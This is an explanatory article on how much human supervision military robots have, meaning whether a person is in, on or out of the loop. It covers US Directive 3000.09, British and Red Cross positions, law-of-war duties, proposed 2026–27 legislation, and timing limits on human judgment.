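# Where to place the human in the control of military robots: human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop supervision

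## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

Military robots are uncrewed machines that sense their surroundings and act on what they sense. Armed forces use them to scout, stand guard, shoot down incoming rockets and, increasingly, attack. Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop supervision are two ways of keeping a person in charge of them. With a human in the loop, the robot may not take a given step, such as firing, until a person approves it. With a human on the loop (some writers say "over the loop"), the robot takes the step by itself unless a person watching stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the step once the machine is active. These terms come from the engineering of automation and remote control, and now appear in weapons policy, sales brochures and campaigns for a ban.

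### The control loop and where a person fits

A control loop is a repeating cycle in which a system senses something, decides what to do, acts, and senses the result. The German Zaunkönig ("Wren") torpedo of the Second World War is a simple military example. Scharre and Horowitz count it among the first guided munitions in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The torpedo ran straight for 400 meters and then switched on two hydrophones, underwater microphones that picked up the noise of a ship's propeller. A guidance circuit turned their signals into steering commands, the torpedo turned, and its new heading changed what the hydrophones picked up, which started the cycle again. The sensor, computer and actuator (the part that moves something) formed a closed loop, and the submarine's crew had no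 part in it once they had fired.

A person can join a loop like this in more than one place. In direct teleoperation, the person does the computer's job, watching the sensor picture and working the actuators by hand, as in flying a radio-controlled aircraft. The engineer Thomas Sheridan distinguished this from supervisory control, in which the computer runs the inner loop while a person sets its goals and occasionally intervenes. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) redraws Sheridan's diagram of supervisory control to show a sensor-actuator loop that can run without a person, and an extra circuit that runs from the loop to a person and back. The person can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine through that circuit.

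The extra circuit has two halves, one carrying information from the sensors to the person and the other carrying instructions back toward the actuators. Either half can fail alone. An operator who loses only the command link can still watch the video but can't send orders, while one whose video freezes can still send orders but has to guess what is happening. Supervisory control in Sheridan's sense covers both a robot that waits for its supervisor, who is then "in" the loop, and a robot that doesn't wait, whose supervisor is "on" the loop.

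### Three roles and three official categories

The best-known definitions of the roles come from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It began by sorting robotic weapons according to how much people take part in their actions. Two days later, the US Defense Department issued its own policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, which set out three categories. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and its categories correspond roughly to the loop terms as follows.

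| Person's role | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Pentagon category, 2023 | If the person says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Robot can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command" | Semi-autonomous weapon system | The robot does not fire |
| On the loop | Robot does so under "a human operator who can override" its actions | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | The robot fires |
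| Out of the loop | Robot does so "without any human input or interaction" | Autonomous weapon system with no operator supervision | The robot fires, and nobody could have stopped it |

The directive's terms don't quite match the loop terms in a few places, and this causes real confusion. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". As Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, that covers supervised weapons as well as unsupervised ones, so an American official who calls a weapon autonomous has not said that nobody can stop it. Human Rights Watch's own term, "fully autonomous", also covers some on-the-loop weapons, but its test is whether the operator could act, rather than whether the operator has to. It therefore includes weapons whose supervision is so limited that the person might as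 well be absent.

The two definitions in the first row of the table also differ in a subtler way. Human Rights Watch ties the in-the-loop role to a command that comes before force. The Pentagon ties its semi-autonomous category to target selection, so the weapon may engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A "fire and forget" missile, which nobody can recall after launch, can qualify as semi-autonomous on that test, and the Wren torpedo would too. Scharre and Horowitz class the Wren as a weapon with a human in the loop because a submarine crew found a ship and then fired at it, although the torpedo steered itself for the rest of the run. For some cruise missiles, hours can pass between the human decision and the impact, and by then the person who made the decision may have no current view of the target.

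The wording has changed little since 2012. The 2023 text drops the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed, but it defines an operator as a person, so the change has no obvious effect. A larger revision may be coming, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, concerned about what a rapid rewrite might remove.

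### Consent and veto

In practice, a person in the loop must consent before the robot acts, so the robot does nothing if they do not respond, whereas with a person on the loop, the robot goes ahead unless they veto the action.

An operator who says nothing may have looked at the target and been satisfied, but may also have been looking at another screen, still reading the display, unsure, or shouting into a jammed radio. A robot that needs consent will hold fire in all these cases, which may mean losing a target or letting an incoming missile through, whereas a robot that the operator can only veto will fire in all of them, even if it has made a mistake. Designers therefore have to choose which of these errors to accept when the operator doesn't respond. Wilson and colleagues ask designers of decision systems in general whether the machine acts unless somebody halts it or needs a positive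 instruction. They also recall an older aviation term, "management by consent", for automation that requires the pilot's involvement and so keeps the pilot at least partly aware of what the aircraft is doing.

That is a point in favor of consent, though a person can also approve by reflex, and very short deadlines make the two roles hard to tell apart. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, sends its operator a recommended response within a split second of detecting a threat. The operator must immediately decide whether to give the command to fire, which is formally consent. Accounts of a comparable American system, the Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar (C-RAM), disagree about which role the operator has. Human Rights Watch cites an Army publication in which the operator certifies the target, which sounds like consent, but also quotes the robotics writer Peter W. Singer, who says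 the operator "really only exercises veto power", with half a second to use it and little inclination to overrule the machine. Half a second leaves little room for judgment in either role. Even then, consent has the advantage that the system does not fire if the operator freezes.

Operators with a veto also differ in what they can stop. Scharre and Horowitz concede that people supervising fast defensive weapons may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement that is already under way, and may only be able to stop the system from doing anything further. The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon allows for this, since it requires that the operator be able to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", not before any damage occurs. Operators are on the loop whether they can cancel the current shot or only the next one, although only cancelling the current shot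 could save the people aboard a misidentified aircraft.

### One robot, several roles

Hardly any robot has only one kind of supervision, although the discussion so far has assumed so for simplicity. An attack is a series of steps called the engagement sequence: detect a possible target, identify it, decide whether to attack, fire, and assess the result. A person can have a different role at each step.

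An armed tracked vehicle might patrol the fence around a base. It drives itself along a route while an operator follows its position on a map and can halt it, so the operator is on the loop for navigation. When its radar detects something moving near the fence, software turns the camera toward the object and keeps it in view, correcting the aim many times a second. Nobody approves the individual corrections or can stop them, so the person is out of the loop for tracking. The software then identifies the object as a man with a rifle and sends the label to the operator with the video. The operator may agree, or may see a farmer with a spade. The gun stays locked until the operator decides that the target is lawful and force is warranted, and sends a command to fire. The person is therefore in the loop for firing. Afterward, the operator looks again to assess whether the shot hit and whether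 there is any reason for another. Designers can easily neglect this last step. If the software judged the result and fired again without asking, the operator would have consented only to the first shot.

Under the Pentagon's definitions, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank them, time the shot and guide the munition, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. Scharre and Horowitz cite a NATO policy document that recommends speaking of autonomous functions rather than calling an entire vehicle autonomous.

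Real machines show the same mixture. The X-47B, an experimental US Navy aircraft, took off, flew a programmed mission and returned in response to mouse clicks from an operator who monitored it but did not fly it. The operator was therefore on the loop for flight. The prototype carried no weapons, so there was no firing role. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could correct their own flight paths after losing the radio signal.

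A person can control the decision to fire but have little control over the steps before it. Scharre and Horowitz describe a pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range, without ever seeing the target, even as an image. A computer presents a contact, usually from radar, and the pilot decides whether to fire after weighing its speed and altitude, whether and how it replied to an electronic identification signal, and the general situation. Most of what the pilot knows about the target has therefore come through a machine. This has been ordinary practice for decades, and Scharre and Horowitz see no great problem in it. But we can't tell who or what selected the possible targets just from knowing that a human decides whether to fire. AI may take a larger part in that selection. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, reports, from internal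 documents that Bloomberg obtained, that the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 which opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

### A drone, a ship's gun and the Harpy

Each of the three roles in the decision to attack a particular target has a well-known example in service. Armed Predator and Reaper drones put a person in the loop. The aircraft provides surveillance, and a crew who may be on the other side of the world make the final decision to fire.

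The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, puts a person on the loop when it runs in automatic mode. The US Navy first installed one on a ship in 1980. It detects approaching missiles or aircraft and fires 20-millimeter rounds at 3,000 to 4,500 a minute. According to the Navy, it handles the whole engagement sequence itself, which consists of search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. The crew can override it if something looks wrong, but they have only seconds to do so. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such supervised defensive weapons, including the Patriot air-defense system. These weapons fire without approval for each shot because people could not give it fast enough to defend against a sudden barrage. Scharre and Horowitz also list the limits that have kept such weapons acceptable. The weapons protect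 bases and crewed vehicles, they target objects rather than people, and their operators are close enough to shut them down by hand.

The Israeli Harpy leaves the person out of the loop. It is a loitering munition, something between a drone and a cruise missile, and its operators launch it toward an area without a particular target in mind. It flies a search pattern until it detects a radar that matches its criteria, then dives into the radar and destroys it. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with the HARM, an American anti-radar missile. The HARM reaches about 90 kilometers at more than 1,200 kilometers an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes and is useless unless the crew already know of a radar to fire it at. The Harpy covers up to 500 kilometers at no more than 185 kilometers an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search. A loitering munition's longer flight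 time and larger search area remove the person from the choice of target, even if its seeker is no more sophisticated than a homing missile's.

Sources disagree about whether the Harpy leaves the human out of the loop. In 2012 Human Rights Watch called it only a precursor to fully autonomous weapons, because people still controlled the decision to use lethal force in all the systems it listed. Three years later Scharre and Horowitz named it as the one loitering munition then in operation that selected and engaged targets with nobody in or on the loop. There was little dispute about the facts: a person decides to launch a Harpy, but nobody decides which radar it will hit. Scharre and Horowitz's classification is more convincing because they specify that the decision they mean is the choice of target, which no person makes.

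### What a machine can do and what its operators let it do

The same hardware can support more than one role for the human. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Altius 600 and 700, drones from the American defense company Anduril, can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group when they run on Anduril's Lattice software, and each can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort. If units use it this way, the drone attacks only with the operator's consent, even though it could operate with the human holding only a veto, and a potentially autonomous weapon is in practice semi-autonomous.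 The evidence for this is thin, since it is a manufacturer's description of its own product from three years ago. However units use the Altius, the human's role depends on what the operators permit the machine to do, within the limits of its capabilities.

Other weapons raise the same issue in less reassuring ways. South Korea's sentry robots on the border with the North detect people and alert soldiers, who decide whether to fire. Human Rights Watch reported that the robot could not fire without a human command, but also that an engineering journal had described an automatic mode in which it could. The maker of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, states that a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes in full. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's possible use in Libya against retreating forces with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had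 acted autonomously there, which the maker disputes. If only a setting or a standing order keeps a person in the loop, a commander can remove that person without changing the hardware, and an observer on the ground would have trouble telling.

### Which loop?

The main complaint about this vocabulary is that the people who use it rarely say which loop they mean. Wilson and colleagues distinguish several loops that the phrase "human in the loop" conflates. In a control loop, instructions go back to the machine and change what it does. In an information loop, a person is only told what is happening, as when a colleague promises to keep someone in the loop without expecting them to act. In a learning loop, people correct a model's output so that the model improves, but this provides no oversight of a system already in use. Listeners tend to assume that "human in the loop" means a control loop,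 when the speaker may be able to vouch only for an information loop. Wilson and colleagues call the result "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

"The loop" has other meanings in military and legal usage. Soldiers may have in mind the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd (ABC 17 News). It describes a whole cycle of decision-making in combat, and a commander can be inside it without seeing a particular shot. In law, *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites scholars who use "the loop" to mean an algorithmic decision-making process.

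The ambiguity appears in official statements. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cited Directive 3000.09 in saying that a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous functions. This may be true if the loop includes the officer who orders the weapon into action, but it is not true of target selection, because the directive defines weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator and sets out a process for approving them.

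Scharre and Horowitz reply that the terms work well enough once they are attached to a task. They argue that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous or semi-autonomous without naming the function. A toaster and a land mine both run on simple switches with the human out of the loop, but only the land mine causes concern. Their three categories all concern one decision, the selection and engagement of specific targets, so they can classify a weapon like the Harpy without much trouble. This would not fully satisfy Wilson and colleagues, who doubt that the metaphor suits decision software at all, because information flows into such a system from many places and the result does not routinely flow back to them. But they accept that human supervision has always been part of the design of robots, where a real circuit runs from sensor to actuator. For an armed robot, then, their objection applies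 to vague use of the metaphor, not to the metaphor itself. It has more force against software that recommends targets to a headquarters staff.

Some cases remain unclear even when the decision is named. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as all tanks of one model. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. A person chose that formation, but the definition does not make clear whether the choice still holds for a lone tank under some trees two kilometers away, which may not have belonged to the formation. It is also unclear whether anyone is still in the loop when a drone attacks that tank.

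## What law and policy require of the human role

If the drone picked out that lone tank by itself, US policy treats the drone as an autonomous weapon, and senior Pentagon officials should have approved it twice before it reached the brigade. If the brigade's choice of the formation still covers the tank, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no such approval. The policy does not rule out the attack in either case. It does not require a human in the loop for every use of lethal force, although many people, including some officials, believe it does.

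### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive never uses the phrase "in the loop". Because the rule names commanders as well as operators, the judgment can come from an officer who sends the weapon out and never sees the target. A separate paragraph covers conduct and requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

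The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that human judgment in this sense means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The primer adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". Breaking Defense (2023) reports that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the directive's 2023 revision, told reporters on the day of its release that the directive sets requirements but bans no particular weapon.

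The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 white paper, the US government called it "a flexible term" and explained that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. This flexibility is reasonable, because the scrutiny that makes sense before a strike on a city street would take too long when a missile is a few seconds from a ship. But it also makes the standard hard to fail, since an official can always argue that very little supervision was appropriate for a particular weapon.

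The directive's other requirements are more definite, and an inspector can check them without settling what "appropriate" means. The operator's display must show which actions the person performs and which the system performs, give feedback on the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The directive acknowledges that some risk will remain. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not as avoiding all risk by never firing.

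### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive controls autonomous weapons mainly through a review by senior officials. Before formal development, a weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest US military officer. Before fielding, it needs approval again from the policy under secretary and the vice chairman, and also from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. The table shows how the rules apply to some simple cases.

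| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drone whose crew selects every target | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship | No | Local defense against objects |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat on deployment | No | Defense of a robot against objects |
| Jammer that disables enemy drones by itself | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
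| Supervised gun that fires on people rushing a base fence | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover objects only |
| Supervised drone that hunts for tanks | Yes | Not defensive |
| Loitering munition that chooses which radar to hit | Yes | No supervision, and not defensive |

The exemptions for supervised guns are narrow. For bases and crewed vehicles, they cover only attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. A weapon that searches for targets or shoots at people therefore needs the review even with a human on the loop. An exempt weapon must still meet the general rule on human judgment and pass the ordinary testing and legal reviews.

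In the first stage of the senior review, officials must check the design, including whether it allows for human judgment in the way the military plans to use the weapon and whether it accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. In the second, they must see a demonstration that the interface, doctrine and training allow people to exercise that judgment. They must also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

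The directive partly addresses the concern that a commander could remove the person from the loop by changing a setting. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field such as space, must prevent anyone from using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption without specific approval. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also needs review. But semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone like the Altius can complete an attack alone, but its operators are supposed to approve each one. It could therefore escape review on the ground that nobody intends to use its full capability.

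The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The weapon would still have to meet the general rule on human judgment, but the officials who normally verify that it does would not have done so. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must tell Congress whenever it issues a waiver.

Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviewers are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since required an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The directive sets out how a weapon can be approved but doesn't show whether any has been. Just Security therefore infers too much when it takes the directive to mean that the US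 military does not currently authorize any fully autonomous offensive weapon, though it concedes that no official has said so.

The directive also doesn't cover mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or any system that is not a weapon system. Software that recommends targets to a headquarters seems to fall into the last group, even if officers accept most of its recommendations. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole AI-supported sequence from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover such software, but officials would have to decide where the weapon system begins and ends.

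### The tanks that scatter

The semi-autonomous exemption depends on the idea of a "specific target group", and none of the examples in the directive's glossary covers a group that breaks up. In the case of the scattered tanks, the brigade's choice can be read as selecting those particular vehicles, which then remain selected wherever they go, or as selecting a cluster of vehicles at a known place, in which case the selection ended when they scattered.

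The first reading is reasonable if something has kept each tank in view since the brigade made its choice. If nothing has, a drone that finds a tank under some trees can identify it only as the right type of vehicle, and under the glossary a type is not a specific group. Once out of view, a tank moving at 30 kilometers an hour can be 10 kilometers away after 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometers. After 40 minutes the circle is four times as large and may contain other units' tanks, or a farmer's tractor that looks like a tank on a poor sensor.

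Just Security doubts that confining the drones to the area where the brigade sent them would solve the problem, and says it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful attack on a straggler. Two other parts of the directive help a little. Homing munitions that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous only if the unit's tactics "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on, and scattering lowers that probability. The rule on time and area leaves the limits to the commander, who could specify that the selection expires after ten minutes, or two kilometers from where the tanks stood. A drone past the limit would then have to request approval again or break off.

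### The 2026 update and Congress

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5 to issue an updated directive, and ordered a review every year after that. The 90-day deadline is for a new text, although press reports have sometimes called it a review. The memorandum doesn't specify the human role. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also for controllable AI, defining controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This definition is closer to human-on-the-loop than to human-in-the-loop supervision.

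Senator Gallego objected partly to the speed. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quoted the senator crediting the existing directive with keeping weapons within geographic limits, allowing for termination and making them resistant to manipulation by an enemy. Gallego feared that hastily fielded weapons would attack American troops. An accident could also lead a host country to restrict US bases or overflights, which would give adversaries a reason to cause one deliberately. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was less worried, telling NOTUS that the armed forces want weapons that work and that the 2023 text was flexible enough for new technology. Horowitz also said that Congress could usefully write into law the human role in decisions about force.

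The deadline passed on September 3. No new version had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 directive remains the best guide to US policy. If the Pentagon changes it, the law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days and explain why. A new Autonomous Warfare Command would use many of these weapons. A Pentagon memo of November 30 calls for it to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

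A dispute with an AI company had already shown how little the existing rules forbid. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require its vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon retaliated in February and March with coercive measures that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls unprecedented. US law did not require a person to approve every attack. If it had, "any lawful use" would have excluded fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides would have had much less to argue about on that point.

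The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed firmer rules in its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027, which it completed on June 10. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Similar words come from a provision by Senator Mark Kelly that O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, described as a way to keep lethal authority with humans. The more practical additions, as the Arms Control Association lists them, are that a system must:

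- allow human operators to supervise it, and give them adequate data to do so;
- include a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that enables manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and ban the use of AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

Read literally, the bill's duty to allow supervision goes further than the current directive, because a munition with no data link after launch could hardly meet it. The duty would make human-on-the-loop supervision the minimum, but would not require a human to approve each shot. The committee's text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what human judgment would involve. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have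 to check that the weapons work as expected, also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

These were proposals from one committee. In mid-June the bill had not reached the Senate floor, and its provisions can become law only if they remain in the bill through the Senate vote and negotiations with the House. Those negotiations would have to reconcile different language, because a House Armed Services subcommittee text had its own sections on updating the policy for autonomous systems and on a program for reporting AI incidents.

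### Britain, the Red Cross and the United Nations

British policy sounds stricter than American policy but is similarly flexible. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the UK Ministry of Defence's policy statement of June 2022, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". But the ministry accepts that people can exercise control by setting a system's operating limits beforehand, not only by supervising it in real time. A munition with no live supervisor could therefore be acceptable if its limits were tight enough. "Context-appropriate" has the same drawback as "appropriate" in the American policy, because the ministry itself decides what the context calls for.

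The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, wants new binding rules. In May 2021 it recommended that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. It also called for effective supervision by people who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time. Under these rules, a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles could stay in service. A Harpy would have trouble meeting the supervision requirement, and a sentry gun that fired on people by itself would be illegal even under close supervision.

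Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The talks proceed by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a preemptive ban, which the United States does not support. Support for some kind of action is much wider, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for further consultations. The UN Secretary-General had set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty. In July 2026 Just Security reported that the talks had made modest progress but achieved none of their core goals, partly because governments still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. The expert group was due to report to a conference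 of the treaty's members in November 2026, where any mandate to negotiate would again need consensus.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Armed forces have legal duties that apply to any weapon. The three most relevant here are distinction, proportionality and precaution, which are set out in a 1977 additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires people to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the core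 of these duties as customary law.

These legal duties fall on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, who can discharge them before launch, during the attack or both. The rules do not refer to a loop, but they do require that somebody knows enough for the judgment to be sound, and that the facts behind it still hold when the weapon strikes.

Software can do part of the work of distinction when a target has a clear signature, such as the signal of an air-defense radar, which few civilian objects emit. A man with a rifle is much harder to classify, since he may be a soldier, a shepherd, or a wounded fighter whom the law protects. Proportionality is harder still for software to assess, because it compares civilian harm with a military advantage that depends on the rest of the campaign and that no sensor can measure. For example, destroying a radar might be worth a great deal on the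 morning of an air raid and almost nothing the day after.

A Harpy munition may search for radars for more than two and a half hours, and the officer who launches it must make a judgment that holds for every radar it could find in that time, including one the enemy has parked beside a hospital. The officer can make this easier by choosing a smaller area, a shorter search or a region without civilians. Or a supervisor could watch through the munition's camera, if it has one, and call off the attack. Limits set beforehand and live supervision can partly substitute for each other, and the law doesn't prescribe how to combine them.

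The duty to cancel an attack applies only to what people can feasibly do, so it does not require a human on the loop at all times. States have long used missiles that nobody can recall, and the law does not ban them. The duty has more influence on the choice of weapon. If two munitions would do the job equally well but a crew can recall only one, the duty to choose means that reduce civilian harm is a strong reason to use the recallable one when civilians might be nearby.

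### Whether human control has to be live

Many campaigners and scholars consider these duties insufficient and want a further requirement of "meaningful human control", a term that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. The term has no agreed definition. In one of the more careful attempts to define it, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini give the human three jobs: to act as a fail-safe who prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, to be answerable for violations, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. They would require people to choose the targets by default, but would allow less human control in agreed exceptions, such as defense against incoming projectiles.

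The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argues that weapons with no live supervision can be permissible. Suppose a navy launches a munition that attacks only one type of warship radar, lets it search for 20 minutes, and confines it to a patch of open sea that patrol aircraft have just confirmed is clear of civilian ships. A supervisor on shore would see a radar signal that the munition had already matched, and would have little reason to object, because the people who set the limits had already made the relevant judgments. In a March 2018 white paper, the US government went further and argued that automated targeting can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and less risky for civilians.

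The fail-safe argument depends on whether live supervision would catch the error. It probably wouldn't in the open-sea case, but it might over a town if the supervisor had a clear view and enough time. However, witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their testimony weakens the claim that an approval button gives meaningful control, but it does little to support unsupervised weapons, because they have no supervisor to catch errors.

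Accountability is again fairly clear in the open-sea case, because the officer who set the area, the time and the type of target can answer for all three. It is harder to assign in the case of the scattered tanks, where the commander chose a formation, the software selected the tank, and each choice looks defensible on its own. Putting an operator in the loop would identify someone to hold responsible, but an operator who had only a few seconds and a blurred image could not have prevented the mistake. Narrower limits, such as a selection that expires, would do more to connect the attack with a decision that a person made.

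The claim about moral agency is the hardest to test. It is weakest against weapons that attack other machines, which even supporters of meaningful human control usually accept. When the targets are people, it is difficult to see how limits set in advance could be enough. A radar that matches the target signature at launch will still match it an hour later, but a soldier who was a lawful target at launch may by then have been wounded or have surrendered, and attacking that soldier would be illegal. A commander can set the area and duration of the attack beforehand but can't know whether this will happen.

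## Whether a person can act in time, and over how many robots

A supervisor watching through a camera could call off an attack when a soldier surrenders, but only if there is enough time to notice the surrender, decide, and get the order to the weapon. Depending on the engagement, the time available may be minutes or a few seconds. A supervisor of several robots also has to divide that time among them.

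### The time budget

The time available is the distance to the threat divided by the speed at which the gap shrinks. Suppose a ship's radar first detects an incoming missile at 20 kilometers. At 300 meters per second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile will arrive in 67 seconds, and at 900 meters per second it will arrive in 22.

The crew has only part of this time to decide, because the other steps take up the rest. Software first has to pick the missile out of the background, work out its course and classify it. The result has to reach the operator's screen, and the operator's command has to travel back to the launcher. The interceptor then needs time to fly out and meet the missile far enough away that debris won't hit the ship.

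The table gives a time budget for each missile. The deductions assume round numbers for illustration: five seconds of processing, one second of link delay, and an interceptor that averages 1,000 meters per second and must destroy the missile at least two kilometers from the ship. In the last row, the crew need three seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit, and one approval covers both shots.

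| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the missile is 2 km away | 60 s | 20 s |
| Machine processing | −5 s | −5 s |
| Link delay, both ways | −1 s | −1 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −2 s | −2 s |
| Left for human judgment | 52 s | 12 s |
| Left for judgment if the crew want time for a second shot | 45.5 s | 2.5 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time for judgment by more than three-quarters, because the other steps take as long as before. A crew that wants a second shot in reserve against the faster missile has 2.5 seconds, enough to press a button but not to check anything.

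The crew also has more time if it can detect the missile earlier. A radar that picks up the faster missile at 40 kilometers, perhaps from an aircraft, adds 22 seconds. The machine steps take no longer than before, so the time for judgment rises from 12 seconds to 34. When an engineer says that a person has no time to approve a shot, a better-placed sensor might provide that time, although it may cost much more than removing the approval step.

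The link delay is close to zero for a crew aboard the ship but longer for a drone crew on another continent. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometers up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and come down. Sending video to the crew and a command back to the drone therefore takes about half a second, plus any time for compression and decryption. A car at 20 meters per second moves ten meters in half a second. The delay hardly matters if the crew have been watching one parked truck for an hour, but it matters if the truck is about to drive into a crowd.

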